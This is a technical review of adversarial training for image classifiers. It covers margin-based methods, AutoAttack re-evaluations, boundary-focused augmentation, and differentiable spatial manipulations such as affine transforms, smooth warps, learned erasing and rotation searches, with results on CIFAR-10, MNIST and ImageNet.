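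The theory also explains why large limits can make training fail. At the start of training, almost every margin is close to zero, so a large limit exceeds nearly all of them. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 24/255, standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 ended with 10.9% clean accuracy, little better than guessing. When Ding and colleagues raised the limit gradually from zero over 50 passes, it reached 58.4%.

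### What stronger attacks found

The table gives the $\ell_\infty$ results of Ding and colleagues on CIFAR-10. They attacked each network from ten random starting points and also tested it on altered images made for 31 other networks. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all 320 attacks. MMA-32 is MMA training with $d_{\max}$ set to 32/255. TRADES is another training method, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when an attack changes the predicted probabilities.

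| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, limit 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Standard adversarial training, limit 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| MMA-32 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

At 8/255, MMA-32 was only 0.7 points more robust than standard training with that limit, and its clean accuracy was 0.8 points lower. TRADES was almost six points ahead of MMA-32. The advantage of MMA training appeared under larger attacks. At 16/255, it was well ahead of standard training with the smaller limit, and it avoided the heavy loss of clean accuracy caused by training with the larger limit. This is useful when the strength of an attack is unknown.

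*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and used it to retest published defences. The MMA network's robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 47.18% to 41.44%. A network from standard adversarial training fell less, from 47.04% to 44.04%, and also had higher clean accuracy. TRADES had 53.08% robust accuracy at an almost identical limit. The networks differ in more than their training method, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign that MMA training improves robustness at this limit.

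Much of the difference came from the choice of wrong class. Against one of AutoAttack's component attacks, the MMA network kept 50.26% accuracy when the attack could move toward any wrong class. Accuracy fell to 41.74% when Croce and Hein ran the attack toward each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The same change lowered the standard network's accuracy by only 1.75 points. The search in MMA training doesn't try the classes separately either, so it may have repeatedly missed the same nearby boundaries. This cannot be the whole explanation, since standard adversarial training relies on a similar search. Ding and colleagues had also noticed that training on boundary copies alone made the loss so flat around each image that gradient searches became less effective. They added the original images to the loss to correct this, perhaps with only partial success.

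The $\ell_2$ version of MMA training did much better under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy at a limit of 0.5 fell only from 66.18% to 66.09%. The four other $\ell_2$ defences in the comparison still scored at least slightly higher.

Brooks and colleagues show that testing against a single attack can greatly overstate the robustness of networks trained to widen their margins. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, with a loss that estimates each input margin from the logits and their gradients. They began with a period of ordinary training and gave extra weight to the narrowest margins. The network kept 49.26% accuracy under one gradient attack at 8/255, but only 0.13% under AutoAttack. They also trained VGG-16 with DyART, the method of Xu and colleagues, which follows Ding and colleagues in calculating how the margin at the nearest boundary point changes with the weights. The DyART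 network had lower accuracy under the single attack, at 33.52%, but kept 33.24% under AutoAttack.

When Brooks and colleagues added a better boundary search to the simpler loss, the distance estimate became more precise, but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at zero. They suspect that DyART's gain came from its accurate margin gradient, which fits the theorem. However, DyART differs from the simpler loss in several ways, and they did not test the gradient on its own.

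Even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack may succeed where it fails. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe networks that come with a guarantee instead. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a network is the largest factor by which it can amplify a change in its input. If $L$ is known and distances are in $\ell_2$, the input margin of a correctly classified image is at least

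$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

where $m$ is again the logit margin. Multiplying the last layer by ten multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by ten, so it no longer makes an image look safer. For an ordinary network, simple estimates of $L$ are usually far too large and the guaranteed distance is tiny. Engineers therefore build networks from layers that cannot amplify a change at all, and train them to produce large logit margins. Adversarial training of any kind, including MMA training, offers no such guarantee.

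### Stopping the attack early

Zhang and colleagues adapt the change to each image with less computation. Their method, friendly adversarial training, looks for the lowest-loss altered image that the network misclassifies by at least a small amount. If no change within the limit causes an error, it uses the altered image with the highest loss. In practice, it stops PGD a set number of steps, $\tau$, after the first wrong prediction. Setting $\tau$ to the maximum number of steps gives standard adversarial training.

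With $\tau = 0$, the sample ends within one step of the boundary. Networks trained this way had the highest clean accuracy but were less robust than those trained with $\tau = 1$. Beyond $\tau = 2$, clean accuracy continued to fall while robust accuracy levelled off. The robustness gain from $\tau = 0$ to $\tau = 1$ agrees with the LeNet result, where a 5% overshoot was better than none. A sample slightly past the boundary still produces a strong correction after the boundary has moved a little, which may be why a small overshoot helped in both experiments.

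Stopping early also saves computation, since each PGD step needs a backward pass through the network. At first, most images need only a few steps to cause an error. The attack needs more as the network becomes more robust, so the samples become harder without a schedule. This helps with the problem Ding and colleagues identified, that the limit can exceed the margins early in training. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training broke down once the limit exceeded about 0.06 (15/255), while friendly training with $\tau = 3$ started to deteriorate only above 0.09.

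The main gain was in clean accuracy. On a large CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8/255, friendly training reached 89.34% clean accuracy, compared with 87.30% for standard adversarial training. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 46.13% with friendly training and 45.80% with standard training, a difference within the spread between runs. Raising the limit to 16/255 in friendly training increased accuracy under PGD to 49.86% but lowered clean accuracy to 87.00%. When Zhang and colleagues applied early stopping to TRADES, clean accuracy rose from 84.92% to 86.60% and accuracy under PGD fell from 56.61% to 55.98%.

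The baseline figures were copied from other papers, so small differences in training may account for part of the gains. The robustness tests used PGD and two other attacks, but not AutoAttack. Given the MMA network's six-point drop, the robust figures need more caution than the clean ones.

### Producing more samples near the boundary

As adversarial training succeeds, fewer training images can be pushed across the boundary within the limit, so the model learns less from the attacks. *Decision Boundary-aware Data Augmentation for Adversarial Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces CODA, a method that generates additional images that an attack can still push across. CODA uses information from the previous pass through the training set to guide the augmentation toward the boundary.

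CODA modifies mixup, a common augmentation that blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion. Plain mixup pairs images at random, so many blends are not close to a boundary. It also trains the network to change its prediction gradually from one class to the other. Chen and colleagues argue that this gradual change helps ordinary training but harms robustness, which requires the prediction to stay constant around each image. They report that CODA produces a higher share of attackable images than mixup, weakens the gradual change between classes, and improves robustness with several adversarial training methods and datasets.

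*Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (2023) applies a similar idea to networks that learn a series of tasks. It treats the samples that the network misclassified in the previous iteration as boundary data. Adversarial training already identifies these samples, so selecting them takes no extra computation. The method then blends a boundary sample from the earlier tasks with one from the new task to preserve the boundaries that the network learned earlier.

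If two samples lie on the same flat boundary, every blend of them lies on it too. If the boundary is curved, or the samples are near different boundaries, the blend may land well inside one class. A misclassified sample may also be far past the boundary before it is blended. Labeling the blends is also difficult, because an image that is 60% cat and 40% dog belongs fully to neither class. If training on these blends improves robustness, showing that closeness to the boundary was the cause requires a comparison with the same number of blends made from randomly chosen images.

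### Images that are near the boundary from the start

All of these methods move images toward the boundary. Some unaltered training images are already next to it, and researchers disagree about what to do with them. Methods such as GAIRAT and MAIL give them more weight because an attack can easily change their predicted class. MMA training and several other methods alter them less or give them less weight.

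Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested how much these images matter. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8/255 and left misclassified images unaltered. They defined boundary samples as correctly classified images that the network got wrong after an attack limited to 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. Reducing the alteration of these images to 0.8/255 in one experiment and to zero in another hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitably small alteration improved clean accuracy. Robustness dropped sharply when they instead weakened the alteration of all the other correctly classified images.

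The theorem of Ding and colleagues offers an explanation for the first result. An image with a margin below 0.8/255 is far inside the limit of 8/255, so the full alteration raises only an upper bound on its margin, and weakening the alteration loses little robustness. Wang and colleagues explain the gain in clean accuracy by arguing that fully altering these images adds noise that complicates the boundary without teaching the network a pattern that carries over to new images.

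The sizes of the two groups also matter. If boundary samples are a small minority, treating them differently would have little effect on overall robustness, even if each one were important. Weakening the pixel changes to the majority removes most of the adversarial training.

The result is therefore compatible with generating samples near the boundary, because the images that proved vital for robustness started further away and the attack moved them toward the boundary or past it. For images that start next to the boundary, a change of 0.8/255 is enough to reach it, so the recommended treatment resembles what MMA training and friendly training already do. The result is, however, evidence against giving these images extra weight. Wang and colleagues compiled figures for one small network type on CIFAR-10 from several papers with different set-ups. Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT had 37.7% accuracy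 and MAIL 39.6%, while standard adversarial training with averaged model weights had 49.9%. MMA training had the lowest accuracy under attack, 37.2%, but the highest clean accuracy, 85.5%.

Wang and colleagues built a training method on their finding. It alters boundary samples less strongly, and it penalizes the network when its prediction for a blend of two altered copies differs from the blend of its predictions for the unaltered versions. Compared with standard adversarial training on ResNet-18, the method raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. Each change also helped on its own. The best rival method reached 83.42% and 47.72%, and the differences between the two methods are about as large as the spread between runs.

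### Clean accuracy against robust accuracy

Adversarial training generally improves robustness at the expense of clean accuracy, and most of these methods try to reduce that trade-off. The loss of clean accuracy can be large. The VGG-16 network of Brooks and colleagues had 89.24% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 72.81% after DyART. In TRADES, the weight of the penalty controls the trade-off directly. In the figures that Zhang and colleagues quote, increasing this weight from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%.

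A common explanation is that the network must keep its prediction constant throughout a region around every training image. This requires a more complicated boundary, which may fit new images less well. Altered images that have changed class worsen the problem.

The trade-off may be avoidable. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Yang and colleagues that images of different classes in common datasets are usually more than twice the attack limit apart. A classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust on those images, but training may not find one that also works on new images.

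A lack of data may be limiting robustness. Wang and colleagues draw on a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues about points from two bell-shaped clusters in $d$ dimensions. A single labelled example can be enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error, but for a fixed $\ell_\infty$ limit, the number of examples needed for a robust classifier grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{d}/\log d$. Later work showed that the extra examples can be unlabelled. Photographs don't form bell-shaped clusters, so the theorem gives a reason why robustness might need more data, but not an estimate of how much.

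Results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. In the 2020 tests by Croce and Hein, the most robust network at 8/255, trained with additional unlabelled images, had 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.69% clean accuracy. Without additional data, the best result Wang and colleagues reported in 2026 was 52.10%, with 82.80% clean accuracy. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74% by training a much larger network on a very large number of synthetic images. Larger networks and more data have therefore raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 far more than any rule for where an altered image should stop.

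## Affine transforms, smooth warps and learned erasing as differentiable image manipulators

Small pixel changes reach the decision boundary through faint patterns that rarely occur in real pictures. Saberi and Faghih instead rotate and resize images, bend them, or cover part of them. Ordinary data augmentation applies these kinds of change at random, but here gradient descent on the mixed-target loss sets the parameters of each manipulator. In the conference version of their paper, they draw one of the three manipulators at random rather than combining them. Every cycle starts again from the original images, so no sample is both rotated and partly erased.

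Rotating and bending both work by resampling. For every pixel of the new image, the program computes a position in the original and reads the brightness there. The two differ only in how they compute the positions.

### The affine transform

An affine transform shifts, rotates, resizes or shears the whole image. Saberi and Faghih take theirs from the spatial transformer, which Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues introduced in *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015) to make images easier to classify. Inside the classifier, a small network computes six numbers from the input image, and the spatial transformer uses them to crop, rotate and resize the image before the remaining layers process it. On MNIST digits with random rotations, shifts and changes of size, it lowered a convolutional network's error from 0.8% to 0.5% and turned the digits upright. Saberi and Faghih keep the resampling step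 but use gradient descent to find six numbers for each image that make it harder to classify.

The six numbers are the entries of a matrix with two rows and three columns. Each row gives one coordinate of the reading position:

$$x^s = \theta_{11}\,x^t + \theta_{12}\,y^t + \theta_{13}, \qquad y^s = \theta_{21}\,x^t + \theta_{22}\,y^t + \theta_{23}$$

Here $(x^t, y^t)$ is the position of a pixel in the new image, and $(x^s, y^s)$ is the position in the original where its brightness is sampled. Both coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image. With $\theta_{11} = \theta_{22} = 1$ and zeros elsewhere, the image stays the same. Lowering $\theta_{11}$ and $\theta_{22}$ to 0.5 restricts sampling to the central half of the original in each direction, so its content appears twice as large. On an image 32 pixels wide, $\theta_{13} = 0.125$ moves every sampling position two pixels to the right, so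 the content moves two pixels to the left.

Each pixel in the new image gets exactly one value because the transform maps its position back to a position in the original. Mapping the original pixels forward would leave gaps wherever the image expands. Saberi and Faghih print the transform with the two sets of coordinates swapped, but their formula samples the original at the transformed positions, as Jaderberg and colleagues' does. The swap is probably a labelling error, but it matters when reimplementing the method because the direction of the transform determines whether a scaling value of 0.5 enlarges or shrinks the image.

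An affine transform keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. It can slant a whole digit but cannot lengthen the tail of a 9 without changing the loop. With only six parameters, the search may find no mild transform that makes the two class scores equal. Affine transforms can also produce mirror images, half-turns and zooms that push the object out of the frame, and some of these change the class. Jaderberg and colleagues describe a perspective transform with eight parameters, which lets parallel lines converge. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this as the most flexible transform of the whole image that keeps straight lines straight.

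### Why bilinear sampling passes gradients

The computed positions usually fall between pixels. Interpolating the brightness at these positions gives gradient descent a usable gradient, as Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2019) explain in *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation*. If a program copied the nearest pixel instead, moving a position from 3.1 to 3.2 would leave the brightness unchanged, so the gradient would be zero, and moving it from 3.49 to 3.51 would make the brightness jump.

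Bilinear sampling takes a weighted average of the four pixels around the position, with more weight on the closer ones. If $U_{nm}$ is the original brightness in row $n$ and column $m$, and the position $(x, y)$ is in pixels, the new brightness is

$$V = \sum_n \sum_m U_{nm}\,\max(0, 1-|x-m|)\,\max(0, 1-|y-n|)$$

The two maxima are zero for every pixel at least one column or one row away, so at most four terms remain. Along a single row, a position a fraction $t$ of the way from a pixel of brightness $a$ to its neighbour of brightness $b$ gives

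$$V = (1-t)\,a + t\,b, \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = b - a$$

If the neighbours have brightness 10 and 50 and the offset is 0.25, the new pixel has brightness 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20. The gradient is 50 − 10 = 40 per pixel of shift, so moving the position another tenth of a pixel to the right raises the brightness to 24.

With two rows, the horizontal gradient is also a weighted average. Suppose the row below contains 20 and 80, and the position lies halfway between the rows. The upper row gives 20 and the lower row gives 35, so the new pixel has brightness 27.5. The horizontal gradient is the average of the two rows' gradients, 40 and 60, which is 50. The vertical gradient is the difference between the two rows' values, 35 − 20 = 15.

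The chain rule carries these slopes back to the parameters. The gradient for $\theta_{11}$, which controls horizontal size, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{11}} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial V_i}\,\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial x_i^s}\,x_i^t$$

The first factor is the frozen classifier's gradient at new pixel $i$. The second is the slope from bilinear sampling, converted to coordinates that run from −1 to 1. The third is the pixel's horizontal position, which gives the most weight to pixels near the left and right edges because resizing moves them furthest. For $\theta_{13}$, which shifts the image, the third factor is 1 for every pixel.

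The slope is ambiguous when a position lies exactly on a pixel, as every position does when the search starts from the unaltered image. If three neighbouring pixels have brightness 10, 50 and 30, a step right from the middle one lowers the brightness by 20 per pixel, and a step left lowers it by 40 per pixel. A program that uses the right-hand slope would wrongly predict that a small step left brightens the pixel. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, show that these abrupt changes in slope can carry over to the logit margin, although they sometimes cancel across pixels.

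The kinks also mean that the effect of rotating and shifting an image together is not always the sum of the two separate effects, even for very small changes. Bounja and Sakat tested this by predicting whether the classifier's top class would change for 16,384 transformed versions of 256 photographs. Adding up the separate effects gave the wrong answer for 11.97% of the versions, and treating the changes jointly lowered this slightly, to 10.23%. During a search, the kinks matter mainly at the first step, because later positions rarely land exactly on pixels.

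A more lasting weakness is that the gradient depends only on adjacent pixels. In the black background of an MNIST digit, all neighbours have the same brightness, so the gradient is zero. Only the edges of the strokes contribute, and the gradient there describes the effect of a tiny movement, not of a 30-degree turn. Jiang and colleagues tested how much this matters by optimising a transform for one image at a time to recover random rotations, shifts and changes of size. Bilinear gradients found the right alignment less often than their own method, which fits a slope to eight random points around each position. The gap was widest on natural photographs.

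Replacing bilinear sampling with their method in a traffic-sign classifier lowered the spatial transformer's error from 6.29% to 6.08% at full resolution. The method made no difference on MNIST, and its backward pass ran at 40% of the speed of bilinear sampling. These networks learned to make images easier to classify, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about hard samples. The alignment test is closer to what Saberi and Faghih do, because it also adjusts the parameters of a single image by gradient descent.

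Bilinear sampling also blurs the image. Shifting a one-pixel-wide white line by half a pixel turns it into two adjacent grey lines at half the brightness. A slightly rotated image may be harder to classify partly because of this loss of contrast.

### The smooth warp

A smooth warp moves different parts of an image by different amounts. Saberi and Faghih start with a field of random numbers between −1 and 1, the same size as the image. They smooth the field with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each number with a weighted average of the numbers around it, and add the result to the grid of positions where the image is sampled. Bilinear sampling at these shifted positions produces the warped image. Gradient descent changes the numbers in the field, while the kernel stays fixed. The smoothing also makes the gradient for each number a weighted average over its surroundings, so nearby numbers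 tend to change together.

Saberi and Faghih's equations give one random number for each pixel, although a displacement needs a horizontal and a vertical part. If the program adds the same number to both coordinates, each point can move only along one diagonal. Two separate fields would allow any direction but double the number of parameters. Saberi and Faghih do not say which method they used.

Because the warp starts from a random field, it has already altered the image before the first gradient step. This manipulator therefore adds some ordinary random variety, and a fair test of the gradient steps would compare its images with images warped by the starting field alone.

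The paper omits details that determine how far the image bends at the start. If the kernel's weights sum to one and its standard deviation is 3 pixels, smoothing shrinks the typical displacement from 0.58 to about 0.05. On an MNIST digit, this is a twentieth of a pixel if the field is in pixels, which is too small to see, but about three quarters of a pixel if the field uses coordinates from −1 to 1.

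Random elastic warping, the older technique behind this manipulator, has a separate control for strength. Wong, Gatt and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding data augmentation for classification*, write it as

$$R_w = R_o + \alpha u$$

where $R_o$ and $R_w$ are the pixel positions before and after the warp, $u$ is a smoothed random field scaled to unit size, and $\alpha$ is the strength in pixels. They used 1.2 pixels on MNIST. At 8 pixels or more, some digits became hard for people to read, because the warp put a kink in a stroke or pushed an important part out of the frame.

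*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) uses a strength of 36 to 38 and a kernel with a standard deviation of 5 to 6. The strength multiplies a random field that smoothing has already shrunk. If the random numbers lie between −1 and 1, the typical displacement is about 1.1 pixels, close to what Wong and colleagues chose. Saberi and Faghih have no such multiplier, and gradient descent sets the strength of their warp.

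Smoothing alone does not keep a warp mild. Doubling the values in the field doubles the displacements and the differences between neighbouring ones. Once such a difference exceeds one pixel, the image can fold over itself. For example, if the pixel in column 10 takes its value from 0.8 pixels to the right (column 10.8) and the pixel in column 11 takes its value from 0.5 pixels to the left (column 10.5), that part of the image is reversed.

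*Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) avoids folds and holes by treating the smooth field as a velocity. The program moves every point along the field for a fixed time, and the resulting warp always has a smooth inverse. A simpler safeguard is to limit the trained field. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) use almost the same recipe as Saberi and Faghih, with a trained field, a Gaussian kernel and bilinear sampling, but they limit the size of each entry in the field to $\varepsilon$. The kernel takes a weighted average of the entries, which cannot exceed the largest of them, so the displacements also stay within $\varepsilon$. The researchers stopped raising $\varepsilon$ when an adversarially trained network fell below 25% accuracy or the images began to confuse people.

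### Flow fields with a smoothness penalty

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let every pixel have its own horizontal and vertical displacement, $(\Delta u, \Delta v)$, and do no smoothing. They call the displacements a flow field. To keep neighbouring pixels together, they add a penalty to the loss:

$$\max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; 0\Big) + \tau \sum_p \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}$$

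The first term measures how far the highest score among the other classes exceeds that of a chosen wrong class $t$. It reaches zero when $t$ ties for the highest score and stays there if $t$ moves ahead. The second term is a penalty that adds up the differences in displacement between each pixel $p$ and its neighbours $N(p)$. Its weight $\tau$ was 0.05 in the main experiments. Once the scores tie, only the penalty is left to reduce, so the loss gives no reward for going further into the wrong class. The mixed-target loss with equal weights is similar in this respect, but the penalty also favours smoother flow fields among those that produce a tie, which the mixed-target loss does not.

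The penalty applies to differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels, so shifting the whole image by five pixels adds no penalty. Rotating a 32-by-32 image by 10 degrees makes the displacements of each pair of neighbours differ by about 0.17 pixels, and the total penalty at $\tau = 0.05$ is about 35 if displacements are measured in pixels. That is far more than a typical gap between logits, so the search will avoid such a rotation even though it preserves the object's shape.

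With this method, Xiao and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 network assign the chosen wrong class to 99.56% of images. In a separate test with photographs, they showed people an altered image next to its original for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the altered one 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. The method needed displacements about 19 times as large on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, so warps that fool a digit classifier are much less subtle.

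The flows were concentrated at the edges of objects. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that edges matter for classification. Bilinear sampling is a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Its slope is large at an edge and zero in a flat area, and the search can only move pixels where the slope is nonzero.

*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that flow fields tend to shuffle pixels within small regions rather than change the overall shape, whatever the value of $\tau$. Such a sample may lie near the boundary, but it resembles pixel noise more than a different way of writing a digit. The Gaussian kernel of Saberi and Faghih suppresses this shuffling more directly, because it largely averages out displacement patterns much finer than the kernel.

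*AutoFFS* (Friedrich, Bieder and colleagues, 2026), a method from medical imaging, combines both approaches. It plans facial feminisation surgery by warping a scan of a patient's skull until classifiers trained on male and female skulls assign it to the female class. The trained parameters are the displacements of a lattice of control points, 32 in each direction, and a smooth curve fills in the movement between them. All displacements start at zero, so the search begins from the unaltered scan. Because unconstrained optimisation is likely to give unrealistic warps, the method adds one penalty on how steeply the displacement changes from place to place and another on how sharply it bends. The second penalty is zero for an affine transform, which has no bending.

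They also measured how much a warp depends on the network that guided it. Warps that crossed the boundaries of six classifiers at once also changed the predictions of separate classifiers for every test scan. Warps guided by only one classifier did so for about 71% of scans. Saberi and Faghih use only the network being trained. This suits their aim of correcting that network's boundary, but some of their samples may not be hard for any other network.

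### Learned erasing

Random erasing, a standard augmentation, blanks out a randomly placed patch of the image. Saberi and Faghih try to choose where to erase. They cover the image with a coarse mask of trainable numbers, for example 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 for a CIFAR-10 image. Upsampling repeats each number until the mask is as large as the image, so each cell of a 4-by-4 mask covers 8 by 8 pixels in all three colour channels. They multiply the image by the enlarged mask and train the mask through the frozen classifier. They then rank the cells by influence on the classification and blank out the most influential ones or fill them with noise.

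The multiplication is differentiable. For the mask value $M_c$ of cell $c$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial M_c} = \sum_{p \in c} x_p\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_p}$$

where $x_p$ is the original brightness of pixel $p$ and $x'_p$ its brightness after masking. A black pixel contributes nothing, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. On MNIST, the mask can therefore respond only to cells that contain part of a stroke.

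Removing cells is a discrete choice made after the gradient steps, and no gradient passes through the ranking. The final image is therefore not the one that gradient descent brought to the boundary. Suppose the logit margin is 2 and lowering two mask values from 1 to 0.7 brings it to zero. Erasing those cells lowers the values to 0, more than three times the change. If the margin kept falling at the same rate, it would end at about −4.7, far inside the wrong class. Erasing a less important cell might leave the image well short of the boundary. Filling a cell with noise introduces a pattern that the mask never contained, so its effect is even harder to predict.

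Saberi and Faghih also do not say whether the most influential cells are those with the highest values, the lowest values or the largest changes, or how many cells they erase. They say at one point that the erased samples should maximise the loss, but the conference version includes the mask among the parameters trained with the mixed-target loss. These two aims can give different masks.

A 4-by-4 mask has so few cells that a direct search would take little compute. Erasing each cell in turn takes 16 forward passes and gives the actual logit margin after each removal. There are only 560 ways to remove three of the 16 cells, so a program could test them all and keep the one with the margin closest to zero. This would bring the sample as near to the boundary as erasing three cells allows, without using gradients.

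Saberi and Faghih see a benefit whichever cell they erase. If the cell shows only background, training on the erased image teaches the network to rely less on that background. If the cell shows an essential part of the object, the network has to recognise the object without that part. This second benefit requires enough of the object to remain visible, because a 7 without its top bar looks much like a 1.

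### What the paper limits and what each manipulator can express

The table uses a 32-by-32 colour image, for which unrestricted pixel changes would have 3,072 parameters.

| Manipulator | Trained numbers | Changes it can make | Changes it cannot make | Limits in the 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine transform | 6 | Shifts, rotations, resizing, shearing, mirror images | Bending, or moving one part alone | None on the six numbers |
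| Smooth warp | 1,024, or 2,048 with two fields | Bending, local stretching and shifting | Fine shuffling of pixels, new colours | Starting values between −1 and 1 and a fixed kernel, but no limit on the trained field |
| Learned erasing | 16 or 64 | Blank or noisy square cells | Moving or reshaping anything | A fixed grid of cells, but no stated limit on the mask values or the number of erased cells |

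Since the mixed-target loss does not penalise large changes either, the search can pass through an extreme rotation or a fold before it reaches a tie between classes. Saberi and Faghih do not report the step size or the number of steps, so it is unknown how much these limit the changes in practice.

The smooth warp has less freedom than its number of parameters suggests. A Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 3 pixels averages over roughly 113 pixels, so a random field on a 32-by-32 image has only about nine regions that move independently. A flow field has 2,048 parameters, as many as a warp with two fields, but nearly all of them can vary independently.

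A more flexible transform makes it easier to reach the boundary, but the changes it produces may not affect other networks. *Perspective-Invariant Attack* tested several transforms for varying images during a search for pixel changes that would fool networks other than the one under attack. Elastic warping succeeded less than 70% of the time at its best strength, more than ten percentage points behind the eight-parameter perspective transform. These transforms were random and served a different purpose, so the result is only indirect evidence that elastic warping gives less useful gradients than a perspective transform.

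Rotations and shifts need their own limits, in degrees and in pixels, because a single limit on displacement would not suit all of these changes. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) caps every flow vector at about 1% of the image size, which keeps the images natural and makes attacks on different networks comparable. On a 32-by-32 image the cap is 0.32 pixels. This rules out even an unnoticeable one-degree rotation, which moves the corners by about 0.4 pixels. A cap loose enough for a 10-degree rotation would have to allow displacements of almost 4 pixels, and a warp that moved neighbouring strokes of a digit that far in opposite directions could make it unreadable.

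## Gradient search and random sampling for hard rotations and shifts

Saberi and Faghih's affine manipulator uses gradient descent to find a hard rotation or shift. Because these transforms have so few parameters, a simple alternative is to try several at random and keep the hardest. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) compared the two approaches in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* and found that random sampling worked much better.

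To keep the altered images looking like the originals, they limited rotations to 30 degrees and shifts to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. The gradient search started from a random angle and shift and took 200 steps of projected gradient descent to raise the loss. Worst-of-10 drew ten random combinations and kept the one on which the network did worst. The grid search tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks on the altered images.

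| Dataset | Unaltered | One random transform | 200 gradient steps | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient search lowered accuracy no more than a single random transform did. The search starts from a random transform, so its 200 steps added almost nothing. Fixed-size steps can overshoot a peak in the loss, so better tuning might have helped somewhat. But 200 gradient steps need 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while worst-of-10 needs ten forward passes.

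For at least 59.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images (62.69% minus 2.80%), the gradient search failed even though the grid contained a transform that fooled the network. Lost image content was not the main cause of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues trained a network on images with a black border added so that nothing fell outside the frame, and the grid search still cut its accuracy to 6.55%.

Even the grid gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a worse angle may lie between its points. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, tested a finer grid of 7,500 combinations. The robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network fell from 70.35% on the coarser grid to 68.28% on the finer one, so the coarser grid missed little.

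### Poor local maxima and flat regions

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of a few random images against the angle and the horizontal shift. The surfaces had many local maxima, often with a low loss. A gradient search climbs to the nearest maximum and stops, even if an angle a few degrees away would cause an error. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient barely indicates which way to move. On ImageNet, the angles that fooled a network often formed several separate ranges, so a network might misclassify a photograph at 8 degrees, classify it correctly at 12 and misclassify it again at 20.

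Gradient searches over pixels work much more reliably, because the maxima they reach tend to have similar, high losses. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that searches over rotations and shifts do worse because they have so few parameters. A search over 3,072 pixel values can usually find some direction that still raises the loss, while a search over three parameters soon has none left. Bilinear sampling probably adds to the problem, since its gradients describe only tiny movements.

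The shape of the surface does not matter to random sampling. If a fraction $q$ of the allowed transforms fools the network, the chance that $k$ draws include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If $q$ is the share of transforms that fool the network on a given image, ten random draws include at least one of them 89% of the time when $q$ is 20%, but only 18% of the time when $q$ is 2%. Engstrom and colleagues found that for most images, few transforms in the grid fooled the network, while for a sizeable minority, 20% or more did. This explains why testing ten random transforms lowers accuracy so much, but still much less than searching the whole grid.

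A more systematic search can escape poor local maxima. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) built GeoRobust, a tool that searches for the combination of rotation, shift and scaling with the lowest logit margin. It divides the allowed parameter range into boxes, computes the margin at the centre of each, and keeps dividing the boxes that could still contain a lower value. Because it eventually divides every box, it cannot stay stuck in one region. It takes a few seconds per ImageNet photograph for a ResNet-50, which is fast enough for testing, but even at three seconds per image, one training pass through ImageNet would take about 44 days.

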